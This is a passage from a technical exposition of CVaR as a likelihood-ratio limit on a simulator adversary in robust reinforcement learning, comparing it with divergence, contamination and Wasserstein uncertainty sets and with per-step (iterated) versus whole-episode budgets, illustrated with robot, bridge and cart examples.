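A likelihood ratio also measures evidence. For an observer trying to tell whether episodes come from the attacked distribution Q or the nominal model P, each episode multiplies the odds in favour of Q by its ratio ξ. Under the worst-case attack, every episode has a ratio of 1/alpha, provided the return has zero probability of exactly equalling VaR. At alpha = 0.05, each episode therefore multiplies the odds against the nominal model by 20.

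One episode in the worst 5% needn't persuade anyone that there is an attack. An engineer who initially gives the attack a one-in-a-thousand chance should raise that to about 2% after one such episode, 29% after a second and 89% after a third. After ten, the likelihood ratio is 20^10 to 1 in favor of an attack. Under the nominal model, the probability that ten episodes in a row fall in the worst 5% is 0.05^10, or about one in ten trillion.

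The bound therefore keeps an attack plausible within one episode, but not necessarily over many. This is easy to miss because CVaR is an average return under Q, and averages suggest many repetitions. Chow and colleagues explain their budget by noting that "the worst cannot happen at each time" within an episode. But the budget resets each time a new episode starts, so the worst can happen in every episode. If a cap of 20 had to cover ten episodes together, an adversary that used the same factor in each could multiply probabilities by only about 1.35 per episode.

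For the robot on the slippery floor, this difference can reverse the choice of route. With a cap of 5 for each crossing, the bridge's lowest average return is about 2.9 points, well below the detour's 8. If the same cap applied once to a whole series of 100 crossings, that figure would be about 8.07, slightly above the detour's. A designer who cares about the robot's total over a season should therefore hesitate to apply CVaR to single crossings, but one who would lose the robot at the first fall has good reason to use it that way.

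The envelope also contains milder attacks that can go unnoticed for much longer. If each move succeeds 90% of the time instead of 95%, no course of events on the bridge becomes more than twice as likely, so this attack is well within a cap of 5. An engineer comparing the two success rates would need about 54 crossings, on average, to gather evidence of 20 to 1 for the lower one, compared with about four crossings for the worst-case attack with a cap of 5.

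Simulator errors usually persist, so they resemble the slippery floor more than a run of bad luck. An attentive engineer would soon correct an error as severe as the worst case in the envelope. The envelope's guarantee is therefore most useful in the first few episodes after deployment, before evidence has accumulated, or for a machine that no one monitors.

### Realistic according to the model

All of these limits compare the attack with the nominal model, which may itself be inaccurate. In Singh's learned simulators of a four-legged robot, at most 0.2% of imagined episodes ended in a fall, though the same policies always fell in a separate physics model. With alpha = 0.05, no permitted attack could have raised the imagined rate above 4%. Allowing an attack that made falls certain would have required a likelihood-ratio cap of at least 500, which means an alpha of 0.002 or less. With that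 cap, an adversary could also make any other one-in-500 event certain, even one unrelated to the simulator's actual fault.

A model can also generate episodes that are physically impossible. The adversary of Foffano and colleagues reweights episodes from a diffusion model, a neural network that generates a whole episode by gradually removing noise, and they acknowledge that these episodes may deviate from real dynamics. Suppose that 1% of a learned model's episodes contain an impossible stumble that ruins the return. A likelihood-ratio cap of 20 lets the adversary raise that share to up to 20% of the training episodes. It would tend to do so because its objective rewards low returns, even when they result from model errors.

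Foffano and colleagues trained their policies under fixed physics and then changed features such as the robot's mass, ground friction and gravity. In some tasks, performance fell under extreme changes but stayed above that of the competing methods. They hypothesize that the adversary generated episodes that were difficult but still plausible under the original dynamics, and that extreme changes in physics fall outside that range. If they are right, the restriction that kept the attacks realistic also left the policies unprepared for such changes.

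A designer can let the adversary change more conditions by making the simulator more random. Reweighting episodes can't change friction if it is the same in all of them. But if the simulator draws a new friction value for every episode, an adversary with alpha = 0.05 can make every episode take place on one of the slipperiest 5% of floors. The designer still has to choose the range of friction values, and the adversary can't go outside that range at any alpha above zero.

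## How does the bound compare with other limits on an adversary, and what does it miss?

The CVaR envelope limits an adversary by capping the likelihood ratio. Other limits use an average of the ratio instead of its maximum, allow events that the simulator never produces, or restrict changes to what the agent observes. At the same alpha, the CVaR envelope fits inside the matching sets for three common measures of distance between distributions, so it gives the adversary less power over very rare accidents. It also excludes some ordinary modelling errors, such as a wrong mass in a deterministic simulator.

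### Limits on an average of the ratio

Kuhn and colleagues describe a general way to measure how far the adversary's distribution Q lies from the nominal model P. The designer picks a convex function φ with φ(1) = 0 and averages φ(ξ) under P. This average is called a φ-divergence. It is zero if the adversary changes nothing, and a designer limits the adversary by setting a maximum for it. Common choices of φ are:

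- ξ log ξ, which gives the KL divergence;
- (ξ − 1)², which gives the chi-squared divergence;
- |ξ − 1|/2, which gives the total-variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to any event.

*Computing Monetary Risk Measures in Linear Time* (Agrawal, Doko and colleagues, 2026) places CVaR in the same family. CVaR's φ is zero for ratios up to 1/alpha and infinite above that, so the cap applies to every outcome, however rare. Under the other limits, an adversary can use a very large ratio on an outcome rare enough to have little effect on the average.

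The likelihood ratio of the worst-case attack also has a different shape under each limit. Under the CVaR cap, the ratio stays at 1/alpha over the bad returns and then drops to zero. Under a chi-squared limit, it falls linearly as the return Z rises, until it reaches zero. Under a KL limit, it falls exponentially, in proportion to exp(−βZ) for some positive β. Under a total-variation limit, the adversary moves probability from the best outcomes to the worst one.

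If the KL limit is log(1/alpha), using natural logarithms, the lowest average return is entropic value-at-risk. Hau and colleagues give its formula for returns:

EVaR(Z) = max over β > 0 of { −(1/β) · log( E[exp(−βZ)] / alpha ) }

Any positive β gives a lower bound on the average return under every permitted attack, much as any threshold does in the CVaR formula.

In the three-step game, the KL adversary at alpha = 1/2 lowers the chance of success in every step from 50% to about 17%, which reduces the mean return from 1.5 to 0.52. The steps stay independent, so the altered game looks like an ordinary miscalibrated simulator. The worst CVaR attack is more unusual because it makes the steps depend on one another, but it lowers the mean return less.

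### Contamination

Another limit comes from robust statistics. In a contamination model, the adversary replaces a fraction ε of episodes with anything it likes:

Q = (1 − ε) · P + ε · R, where R is any distribution

The worst attack gives every replaced episode the lowest possible return. When episodes are replaced, the likelihood ratio can't fall below 1 − ε but has no upper limit, whereas the CVaR envelope caps the ratio but lets it fall to zero.

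Álvarez-Esteban, del Barrio and colleagues (2014), in *A contamination model for approximate stochastic order*, show that the two models are mirror images. A distribution Q has a likelihood ratio of at most 1/alpha exactly when

P = alpha · Q + (1 − alpha) · R for some distribution R

Under the CVaR bound, the simulator is a contaminated version of the attacked world because, as shown earlier, the adversary can only discard nominal episodes. A designer who uses a contamination model instead assumes that reality mostly behaves like the simulator but sometimes behaves differently.

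A total-variation attack combines both kinds of change. *Certifying total-variation contamination by betting on trimmed kernel witnesses* (2026) proves that two distributions are within a total-variation distance of 1 − alpha exactly when some third distribution lies in the CVaR envelopes of both. The adversary can therefore delete up to a fraction 1 − alpha of nominal episodes and fill the gap with episodes of its own. A formula in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) gives the resulting worst average, which in terms of returns is

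alpha · CVaR + (1 − alpha) · (lowest possible return)

In the three-step game at alpha = 1/2, this is half of 0.75 plus half of 0, or 0.375.

### Which sets contain the CVaR envelope?

Suppose that ξ never exceeds 1/alpha. Three short calculations bound the other distances:

- KL divergence is the average of log ξ under Q, and log ξ is never more than log(1/alpha). The KL divergence is therefore at most log(1/alpha).
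- Chi-squared divergence equals E[ξ²] − 1. Since ξ² ≤ ξ/alpha and ξ has mean 1, it is at most 1/alpha − 1.
- Total variation equals E[max(ξ − 1, 0)]. For ratios up to 1/alpha, max(ξ − 1, 0) is at most (1 − alpha) · ξ, so the total-variation distance is at most 1 − alpha.

None of these three limits can be tightened, because the worst CVaR attack reaches all of them if no single return has positive probability at the quantile.

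The chi-squared set also fits inside the KL set. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) proves that Rényi divergence, a family of distances indexed by order, never decreases as the order rises. Order 1 is the KL divergence, order 2 is the logarithm of one plus the chi-squared divergence, and order infinity is the logarithm of the largest ratio. A cap on the ratio is therefore the strictest of the three limits, and a KL limit is the loosest.

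An adversary with a larger set to choose from can do at least as much damage, so EVaR is never higher than CVaR at the same alpha. Agrawal and colleagues also compare a measure they call total-value-at-risk, whose total-variation limit is wide enough to contain the KL set. It is therefore never higher than EVaR, and in the three-step game at alpha = 1/2 it is 0.29.

The inclusions don't hold in reverse, and rare accidents are counterexamples. The table compares the worst attacks in the three-step game and in the earlier example of a one-in-a-million motor fault.

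| Limit on the adversary | Size of the limit | Mean return in the three-step game, alpha = 1/2 | Highest probability of the motor fault, alpha = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack allowed | – | 1.50 | 0.0001% |
| Likelihood ratio (CVaR) | 1/alpha | 0.75 | 0.002% |
| Chi-squared | 1/alpha − 1 | 0.68 | 0.44% |
| KL (EVaR) | log(1/alpha) | 0.52 | 26% |
| Total variation | 1 − alpha | 0.38 | 95% |
| Contamination | 1 − alpha | 0.75 | 95% |

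If the fault again takes 10,000 points off the return, the KL adversary can use it to lower the average return by about 2,600 points, compared with 0.2 for the CVaR adversary. A designer who switches from CVaR to EVaR without changing alpha may therefore get a policy shaped mostly by one-in-a-million events, which is useful if the fault is real and the simulator underestimates it, but harmful if the fault is an artefact of the simulator.

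Contamination and CVaR give the same mean in the three-step game by coincidence. In general, neither set of allowed distributions contains the other, because contamination limits how much probability the adversary can remove from an outcome, while CVaR limits how much it can add.

### A slightly stronger wind

A small change in the average of some random noise can fall outside the CVaR envelope at every alpha. Suppose that a simulator draws sideways gusts from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 metre per second, and that the real gusts have a mean of 0.1. For a gust of strength x, the likelihood ratio is

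ξ = exp(0.1x − 0.005)

The ratio grows without limit as x grows, so the real wind exceeds any cap on it. Yet the real wind's KL divergence from the simulated wind is only 0.005 (0.1²/2), whereas the KL limit at alpha = 0.05 is about 3. Its chi-squared divergence is about 0.01 and its total-variation distance about 0.04, so the real wind falls well within all three averaged limits. Álvarez-Esteban and colleagues prove the stronger result that no reweighting with a capped ratio can turn a normal distribution into one that is at least as low, at every quantile, as a copy shifted downwards.

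For a single gust, this failure hardly matters in practice. The ratio exceeds 20 only for gusts above 30 metres per second, which are 30 standard deviations from the mean and have a probability of roughly 10⁻¹⁹⁶. More generally, let δ be the probability that a real episode has a ratio above the cap. The other real episodes, rescaled to a total probability of 1, have ratios of at most 1/(alpha · (1 − δ)). The real average return is therefore at least

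(1 − δ) · CVaR at level alpha · (1 − δ) + δ · (lowest possible return)

A tiny δ changes the guarantee very little unless returns can be catastrophically low.

The shift is more serious in a long episode because the KL divergences of independent gusts add up. Over 1,000 gusts they total 5, which exceeds the limit of about 3, and the likelihood ratio of the whole episode is above 20 in about 74% of real episodes. Both the CVaR and the EVaR guarantees fail at alpha = 0.05, even though each gust differs from the simulation by only a tenth of a standard deviation. The high ratios also mean that an engineer could usually find strong evidence of the stronger wind in a single episode.

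### A wrong mass in a deterministic simulator

Many physics simulators are deterministic, so a given state and action always lead to the same next state. Suppose a motor pushes a simulated 10-kilogram cart from rest with a force of 10 newtons. After one second, the cart has moved 50 centimetres. If the real cart has a mass of 10.5 kilograms, it moves about 47.6 centimetres. The simulator assigns that position a probability of zero, so no likelihood-ratio cap, however large, admits the real motion. The KL and chi-squared divergences between the real and simulated next-state distributions are infinite, and the total-variation distance is 1, its maximum.

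If the simulator fixes the mass and everything else in the episode, lowering alpha doesn't protect against an error in the mass. Choosing actions at random doesn't help, because each action still has only one simulated result. A wrong friction coefficient causes the same problem.

Adding noise to the simulator makes the divergence finite, but the divergence then depends on how much noise is added. If the final position has normal noise with a standard deviation of 24 millimetres, about the size of the error in position, the KL divergence is 0.5. With noise of 2.4 millimetres it is about 50, and with noise of 24 centimetres about 0.005. The error in the cart's mass is the same in all three cases, so a designer who adds noise for convenience also decides which errors in the mass count as small.

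The problem can get worse as a model improves. Ganguly and Křetínský (2026) point out in *Robust Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* that an agent's learned model may come to give rare disasters zero probability. A KL adversary then can't produce those disasters, just when the agent is most confident. In their test, raising the loss from a disaster with zero nominal probability from 50 to 1,000 didn't change EVaR. CVaR wouldn't change either, because its envelope at the same alpha lies inside the KL set.

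### Moving probability to nearby outcomes

Wasserstein distance accounts for how close outcomes are to each other, even when they aren't identical. It is the least work needed to turn P into Q, where work is the probability moved times the distance it travels. Shifting the cart's whole distribution from 50 to 47.6 centimetres gives a Wasserstein distance of 2.4 centimetres. A Wasserstein set with a radius of 3 centimetres therefore includes the heavier cart, even if the simulator has no noise.

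Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, compare KL divergence with Wasserstein distance using three photographs: the true image, a low-contrast copy and a version too dark to show much detail. Each is summarised by how many pixels have each shade of grey. Measured from the low-contrast copy, the KL divergence is 5.05 for the true image and 2.33 for the dark one, so any KL set centred on the copy that includes the true image must also include the dark one. The Wasserstein distances are 30.7 and 84.0, so the true image is closer by that measure. KL, like other φ-divergences, compares the frequency of each shade separately and ignores how similar two shades are.

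Gao and Kleywegt show that when the nominal distribution consists of N observed data points, a worst-case Wasserstein attack, where one exists, moves the points to more harmful positions and needs to split at most one of them. A CVaR adversary can't change the outcomes themselves.

When Ganguly and Křetínský repeated their test with a Wasserstein set of fixed size, the worst average loss rose by 807.5 as the loss from the disaster grew from 50 to 1,000. They also give a formula for small radii, in which the worst average return is the nominal average return minus the radius times the steepest change in return per unit of distance.

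In exchange, the designer has to choose the distance. A robot's state may combine positions, joint angles and speeds, and no law of physics fixes how many degrees of knee angle equal one metre per second. The choice can change which policy is better. In the earlier example of the slippery floor, the bridge earns 8.57 points on average, the detour earns 8, and a fall lowers the score by 10 points on either route. Suppose the distance between a safe crossing and a fall is 1 on both routes, and the radius is 0.1. The adversary can then add 10 percentage points to the chance of a fall on each, so the averages drop to 7.57 and 7, and the bridge is still better. Now suppose the distance is 3 on the detour, because the holes are three times as far from it as from the bridge. The detour then loses only a third of a point, and its average of 7.67 is higher than the bridge's 7.57.

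The first of these distances puts every pair of different outcomes equally far apart, which turns Wasserstein distance into total variation. An adversary limited by total variation harms safe and risky routes alike, but the CVaR adversary can't harm the detour.

The same thing happens in an example from Ganguly and Křetínský. An agent can crawl across a bridge or sprint, which earns 100 points or loses 1,000 depending on unknown conditions. The radius of the Wasserstein set shrinks as the agent becomes more certain about the conditions. The agent starts to sprint when it is about 98.3% sure that the conditions are good, however strongly the radius depends on its uncertainty. The adversary lowers the value of both actions by the same amount, so an agent that ignored the adversary would switch at the same point. Including new disasters in the set therefore doesn't make the choice any safer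 here.

A designer can combine the two kinds of limit, but the adversary can then no longer introduce outcomes absent from the nominal data. *On Over-Conservatism Under Low-Probability Extreme Events* (2026) limits a weighted sum of Wasserstein distance and KL divergence to make plans less cautious about extreme events. Its proof shows that any positive weight on KL has this effect, because a new outcome would make the sum infinite.

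### From sets to learning algorithms

Robust reinforcement learning usually applies these distances to the next state, separately for each state and action, rather than to whole episodes. *Wasserstein Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2019), an early exception, limits the average Wasserstein distance over states and actions between a reference simulator and a version with adjustable dynamics. *Robust Q-learning Algorithm for Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Uncertainty* (2022) uses a separate ball for each state and action, with Wasserstein distance because its sets can include next states that the reference model never produces. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (2026) gives a planning method for total-variation, chi-squared, KL and Wasserstein sets.

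The choice of distance also affects how much data learning requires. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a total-variation set can make a robust policy easier to learn than an ordinary one, but a chi-squared set never does. A large chi-squared set multiplies the number of samples needed by σ/(1 − γ), where σ is the set's radius and γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.99 and σ = 1, this factor is 100.

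These results assume that the learner can sample the simulator from any state. If it can learn only by acting, it can't collect data on states that only the adversary could reach. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2025) therefore makes an extra assumption for total-variation sets, without which the number of samples can grow exponentially. KL and chi-squared sets satisfy this assumption automatically. Restricting the adversary to states the learner can also reach prevents it from representing a wrong mass, but also makes learning from experience feasible.

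### Small changes to what the agent sees

Attacks on observations are usually limited to a norm ball instead. The adversary may change the numbers in an observation, such as the brightness of each pixel in a camera image, as long as the total or largest change stays below a fixed size. The worst attack is the allowed change that most harms the agent's decision.

Such a limit does not account for probability. A faint pattern of static may be well within the norm ball even though no camera would ever produce it, while a slight turn of the camera yields an ordinary image but changes many pixels by large amounts. Even a small change in the image can make a deterministic policy choose a different action, and the resulting episode may be one that the nominal model would never generate with the same policy.

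*Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that norm-limited attacks barely change the meaning of an image, even when the limit is fairly large. The paper attributes the success of existing defences to this weakness. Its attack produces realistic images that fit the agent's recent history but show a different situation, and it broke the defences they tested. A defence that holds throughout a norm ball can therefore fail on an image that looks more natural to a person than any image at the edge of the ball.

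### Controlling CVaR without a trusted model

All the limits on probability start from a nominal model. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk Via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference*, avoid needing one by adjusting a system while it runs. Their method requires no assumption about where the losses come from, so the conditions may drift, or an opponent may choose them after seeing the system's current setting.

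The system has one adjustable setting, such as the share of a portfolio held in stocks. After each round, the method puts the observed loss into the threshold formula for CVaR. The method makes the setting more cautious if the result is above the target and less cautious if it is below. A second update moves the threshold towards the best value for the losses seen so far.

Chen and colleagues prove that after T rounds, the CVaR of the recorded losses exceeds the target by at most a constant divided by √T. Comparable methods for controlling an average loss achieve a constant divided by T. The rate for CVaR is slower because rare events are harder to learn about. For losses between 0 and 1 and a tail of 5%, the constants in their proofs add up to more than 100, so for the first 10,000 rounds the bound is above 1 and guarantees nothing.

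In the experiments, the method did much better than this bound. One task was to filter toxic answers from a language model as the candidate answers became more toxic over time. The average toxicity of the worst 15% of rounds stayed close to the target of 0.1, though the test was partly synthetic because an automatic classifier supplied the "human" ratings. Another task was to divide money between American stocks and government bonds from 1991 to 2025. Tail losses rose modestly during market crises but stayed near the target over the whole period. Fixed settings, tuned on the first 1,000 rounds, were often far too cautious.

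This guarantee covers losses over many rounds, whereas a risk envelope gives, before deployment, a bound on the average return. The method also needs a setting known to be safe and a measured loss after every round. It suits a portfolio manager, who can hold bonds and look up yesterday's prices. It is less suited to a robot crossing the bridge, because a fall on the first crossing yields only one measurement, which the robot may not be able to use.

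## Should the adversary's budget apply to each step or to the whole episode?

The CVaR envelope caps the likelihood ratio of a whole episode at 1/alpha, with no separate limit for each step, so an adversary can use most of its budget on one transition or spread it over many. A designer can instead cap the ratio of every transition, which gives the adversary a fresh budget at each step. The episode budget leads to static CVaR, the measure used in all the examples so far, and the per-step budget leads to iterated CVaR. Iterated CVaR is known for being too cautious, which is true in the three-step game, but on the slippery bridge it is less cautious than static CVaR. It is also much easier to compute, and it can cover model errors that recur at every step.

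### Splitting one budget over an episode

Chow and colleagues describe an adversary that changes transition probabilities as the episode unfolds. At step t, it multiplies the nominal probability of each possible next state by a factor δ_t, and the new probabilities must again add up to 1. The budget η limits the product of these factors along every possible episode:

δ₁ · δ₂ · … · δ_T ≤ η

Their Proposition 1 states that the lowest average return under such attacks equals the CVaR of the return at level alpha = 1/η.

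The dual formula already equates CVaR with the lowest average return over all episode ratios ξ that lie between 0 and η and have mean 1. What remains is to split each such ξ into factors for the single steps. Let h_t be the history up to step t, meaning everything that has happened so far. The average of ξ over all nominal continuations of h_t, written E[ξ | h_t], is the factor by which the adversary has changed the probability of reaching h_t. The factor for step t is the change in this quantity from one step to the next:

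δ_t = E[ξ | h_t] / E[ξ | h_{t−1}]

When we multiply the factors of an episode, each numerator cancels the next denominator. This leaves the last numerator, ξ, over the first denominator, E[ξ] = 1, so the product is ξ and never exceeds η. Given h_{t−1}, the nominal average of δ_t is 1, so the altered transition probabilities sum to 1 as required. Conversely, any factors that average 1 at each step and stay within the budget multiply to a ratio in the envelope. The two adversaries can therefore carry out the same attacks.

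This argument assumes that all the randomness comes from the transitions. Suppose an agent tosses a fair coin to choose between an action worth 0 and one worth 1, and nothing else is random. The CVaR at alpha = 1/2 is 0, but an adversary that can change only transitions can't lower the average below 0.5. Chow and colleagues avoid the problem by considering deterministic policies. For a randomised policy, the equality holds only if the adversary can also change the probabilities of the agent's actions.

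### How the budget shrinks and grows

Godbout and colleagues update the budget during an episode by dividing it by the factor δ_t of the state that came next. The budget shrinks if the adversary made that state more likely and grows if the adversary made it less likely. A factor can never exceed the remaining budget, because that would leave a budget below 1. Since later factors average 1, some continuation would then break the cap.

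Under this rule, the adversary can't gain budget on average. A next state with nominal probability p occurs with probability p · δ_t under attack and leaves a budget of η_t/δ_t, so it contributes p · η_t to the expected remaining budget. These contributions sum to at most η_t over all next states that the adversary leaves possible.

In the three-step game at alpha = 1/2, the budget is 2. The worst attack gives probability 1/4 each to FFF, SFF, FSF and FFS, and it splits into steps as follows.

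| History | Budget left | Probability of failure next | Factor on failure | Budget after a failure | Budget after a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | 3/4 | 3/2 | 4/3 | 4 |
| F | 4/3 | 2/3 | 4/3 | 1 | 2 |
| S | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 | – |
| FF | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FS or SF | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | – |

The adversary raises the probability that the first step fails from 1/2 to 3/4. If the first two steps fail, its budget falls to 1, so it cannot change the probabilities at the last step. If the first step succeeds, which the adversary had made half as likely, its budget doubles to 4 and it can make both remaining steps fail for certain. Every episode that is still possible contains at least two failures, and the average return is 0.75, which is the CVaR.

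### The adversary needs a memory

In this attack, the probability that the third step fails depends on the first outcome as well as the second. It is 1/2 after FF and 1 after SF, even though the second step failed in both cases.

Chow and colleagues, however, write each factor as a function of only the current and next states, and they describe the attacked process as a Markov chain. Their supplementary proof replaces the product of these factors with an arbitrary weight on the whole episode and then applies the dual formula. This replacement is valid only if every permitted weight splits into permitted factors. The derivation above shows that every permitted weight does when the factors may depend on the full history, but memoryless factors aren't always enough.

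In the three-step game, if the state records only the latest outcome, the best memoryless attack lowers the average return to 0.875 instead of 0.75. The adversary can play the first two steps as before, but it then can't distinguish SF from FF. After either one, it can make the last step fail with probability at most 1/2, because a higher probability would push FFF over the cap.

The repair is to let the transition probabilities depend on the whole history, which is how the lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes: An Introduction Using Convex Optimization and Game Theory* (Grand-Clément, 2026) state the result. The adversary often needs less memory than this, because the worst-case ratio can always be a function of the return alone. It then needs to know only the time, the present state and the reward collected so far. A designer who tests a policy against an adversary without this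 information may overestimate the policy's CVaR.

### A fresh budget at every step

If the adversary can instead multiply any transition probability by up to 2 at every step, whatever it did before, it makes each failure certain. The average return falls to 0, and the likelihood ratio of FFF is 2 · 2 · 2 = 8, four times the cap on a whole episode.

The risk measure that matches this adversary works backwards from the end of the episode. For each state before the last step, it takes the CVaR of the final reward and treats that number as the value of the state. One step earlier, it takes the CVaR of the next reward plus the value of the next state, and so on back to the start. With v(s) for the value of state s, r for the reward, γ for the discount factor and s′ for the next state, the rule is

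v(s) = max over actions of CVaR( r + γ · v(s′) )

This is iterated CVaR, which Hardy and Wirch first defined in 2004, according to *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2022). The paper also notes that an optimal policy for iterated CVaR needs only the current state (and, in a fixed-length task, the time), whereas an optimal policy for static CVaR may depend on the history.

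Osogami (2012), in *Robustness and risk-sensitivity in Markov decision processes*, proved that maximising iterated CVaR is equivalent to a robust problem in which each transition probability may rise to at most 1/alpha times its nominal value. The two problems have the same optimal actions in every state, for any parameter values. The proof uses the dual formula to rewrite the CVaR at each step as a minimum over capped transition probabilities. The result covers fixed-length tasks in which the state and action determine the reward, and a second theorem extends it to random rewards, with a separate cap on their probabilities. The paper defines CVaR first with a tail of size 1 − alpha and then with a cap of 1/alpha, and only the second definition fits the equivalence.

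### Which adversary does more damage?

Chow and colleagues call iterated risk very conservative, because the worst can happen at each step. *Dynamic Capital Requirements for Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, Gupta and Shao, 2024) also cites earlier work in which such risk measures gave overly conservative assessments. How a per-step budget compares with a whole-episode budget depends on how the harm arises.

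| Task | Nominal average | One cap for the episode | The same cap at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-step game, alpha = 1/2 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0 |
| The same game with 100 steps, alpha = 1/2 | 50 | 46.0 | 0 |
| Three-move bridge, alpha = 0.2 | 8.57 | 2.87 | 4.22 |

In the coin-like game, harm builds up from many ordinary failures. Good and bad luck largely cancel over 100 steps, so even the worse half of episodes averages 46 successes. An adversary with a fresh budget at each step prevents this by making every step fail, so iterated CVaR evaluates the policy on an episode with a nominal probability of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰.

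On the bridge, a single slip ends the episode. An adversary with a fresh budget of 5 for each move raises the chance of a slip from 5% to 25% every time, so the robot completes all three moves with probability 0.75³, or 42%. An adversary with one budget of 5 for the whole crossing also starts with a 25% chance of a slip. But its attack makes surviving the first move less likely, so if the robot does survive, the remaining budget grows to 6.3 and the chance of a slip on the second move rises to 32%. If the robot survives again, the budget grows to 8.8 and the chance of a slip to 44%. The robot then completes 29% of crossings. An adversary with a single budget can therefore do more damage than one whose budget renews when the danger is a rare accident that could happen at any of several steps.

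The stepwise cap also makes the result depend on when the agent learns the outcomes. If the three outcomes of the game arrive all at once, there is only one step, and iterated CVaR at alpha = 1/2 equals static CVaR, 0.75. If they arrive one at a time, iterated CVaR is 0, although the return has the same distribution. Grand-Clément identifies this dependence as one of the main drawbacks of iterated measures. Splitting each second of a simulation into smaller time steps could make a policy look worse even if the robot and the floor stay the same.

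A smaller cap at each step reduces the excess caution. In the three-step game, the designer can keep the whole episode's ratio to at most 2 by capping each step at the cube root of 2, about 1.26. The average return under attack is then 1.11, above the static CVaR of 0.75, because an adversary whose budget is split equally across steps can't shift it to the histories where it would do the most harm.

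### Why separate budgets are easier to handle

A set of possible dynamics is rectangular if the adversary can choose the transition probabilities for each state and action without restricting its choices for other states and actions. The name comes from the fact that a point in a rectangle can have any permitted height, whatever its horizontal position. The capped sets in Osogami's theorem are rectangular.

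Grand-Clément explains why this property makes computation easier. Against a fixed policy, the adversary faces an ordinary MDP with the same states as the agent's. The adversary's actions are the permitted transition probabilities, and its reward is the negative of the agent's. It can find the worst choice at each state separately and combine these choices into one overall attack. The designer can then compute a robust policy with the standard method, which repeatedly updates the value of each state from the values of its successors. With a discount factor of 0.95, each round cuts the largest remaining error by at least 5%.

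A budget for the whole episode breaks this separation because a large factor at one state leaves less of the budget for later states. *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (2023) states that, for polyhedral uncertainty sets, robust problems can be solved in polynomial time when the sets are rectangular but are NP-hard in general when they aren't. The paper adds that the sets that make the best use of limited data often aren't rectangular.

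The problem is hard in general, but there may still be a good method for this particular set. Chow and colleagues proposed treating the remaining budget as part of the state, but Hau and colleagues later showed that this can lead to the wrong policy.

### Plans that the agent later regrets

Iterated CVaR also has the advantage of time consistency. Haskell and colleagues call a risk measure time-inconsistent if it ranks one prospect as less risky than another, then reverses the ranking once part of the outcome is known. Applying static CVaR again at the same level halfway through an episode can produce such a reversal.

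Suppose a robot gets stuck at the start with probability 0.4 and earns nothing. Otherwise it chooses between a route that earns 4 points for certain and a gamble that earns 1 point with probability 1/6 and 10 points with probability 5/6. Before the start, at alpha = 1/2, the certain route has a CVaR of 0.8 and the gamble has a CVaR of 0.2, so the designer tells the robot to take the certain route. But if the robot doesn't get stuck and recomputes CVaR at the same alpha, it switches to the gamble, which now has a CVaR of 7 compared with 4 for the certain route.

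The reversal happens because the adversary's budget changes. The worst attack at the start doubles the robot's chance of getting stuck to 0.8, which cuts its chance of getting away from 0.6 to 0.2. If the robot does get away, the adversary's budget for the rest of the episode triples from 2 to 6. The original plan therefore applies a level of 1/6 to the rest of the episode, where the gamble is worth only 1 point. Under iterated CVaR, the level stays at 1/2 throughout, and the gamble is the better choice both before and after the start.

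Grand-Clément reports that, under fairly general assumptions, the mean and the worst case are the only coherent measures that are consistent over time and depend only on the distribution of the return. A designer who wants something between them must give up one of these two properties. Static CVaR gives up consistency over time, so the designer has to commit the robot to a plan that may no longer be the best one by the same measure partway through the episode. Iterated CVaR avoids this problem, but its score doesn't describe a definite part of the return distribution. Haskell and colleagues cite arguments that static measures are easier to specify and closer to what decision-makers mean by an acceptable final outcome. That favours static CVaR where a machine follows a fixed program and its owner cares about the total return.

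### Errors that are there at every step

A wrong model is usually wrong throughout an episode. In the earlier example of a stronger wind, an error of 0.1 metres per second in the average gust was enough to break the static guarantee at alpha = 0.05 over 1,000 gusts.

A cap on each gust's likelihood ratio works for any number of gusts. Even a cap of 1.5 at each step (alpha = 2/3) excludes only gusts above 4.1 metres per second, about one real gust in 30,000. But the same cap lets an adversary raise the average gust to 0.55 metres per second at every step, more than five times the actual error. At alpha = 0.05 per step, the adversary could raise the average to about 2.1 metres per second.

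A rectangular set also lets the adversary choose a different error in every state. A wrong friction coefficient is off in the same direction across the whole floor, but a rectangular adversary can make the floor slippery where the robot needs to stop and sticky where it needs to slide. A cap on each step and a cap on the whole episode are therefore both crude descriptions of a single wrong parameter.

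A reviewer of the 2015 paper by Chow and colleagues asked whether a budget that limits the product of errors over a whole episode had a realistic interpretation or only helped the mathematics. Chow and colleagues replied that the usual rectangular approach estimates a range for each state from data and then assumes the worst value in every range at once, which is often too pessimistic to be useful. If the sizes of the errors at different steps are independent, their sum will probably stay well below the worst case, which makes a shared budget reasonable. But they conceded that rigorously linking their own budget to a statistical model of errors required further work. Their argument gives little support for a shared budget when one mistake in the simulator affects every step in the same way, because the errors are then not independent.

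### Limits in both directions

The same reviewer asked why the adversary needs only an upper limit, since setting the probability of a good transition to zero could be just as harmful. Chow and colleagues answered that probabilities must add up to 1, so the upper limit implies a lower one. But as shown earlier, that lower limit is above zero only for very common events.

Researchers who learn policies from old records often use an explicit lower limit as well. They have to deal with hidden confounders, which are unrecorded factors that influenced both the decisions in the data and the results. If doctors gave a drug mainly to patients who looked strong, and nobody recorded how strong they looked, the records will make the drug seem more effective than it would be for everyone. More records of the same kind won't correct the error. *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian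 Marginals* (2023) shows that the bias depends on how much the hidden factor changed the doctors' choices, and that this influence can be arbitrarily large without further assumptions. Someone who knows the field therefore has to choose a limit, Λ.

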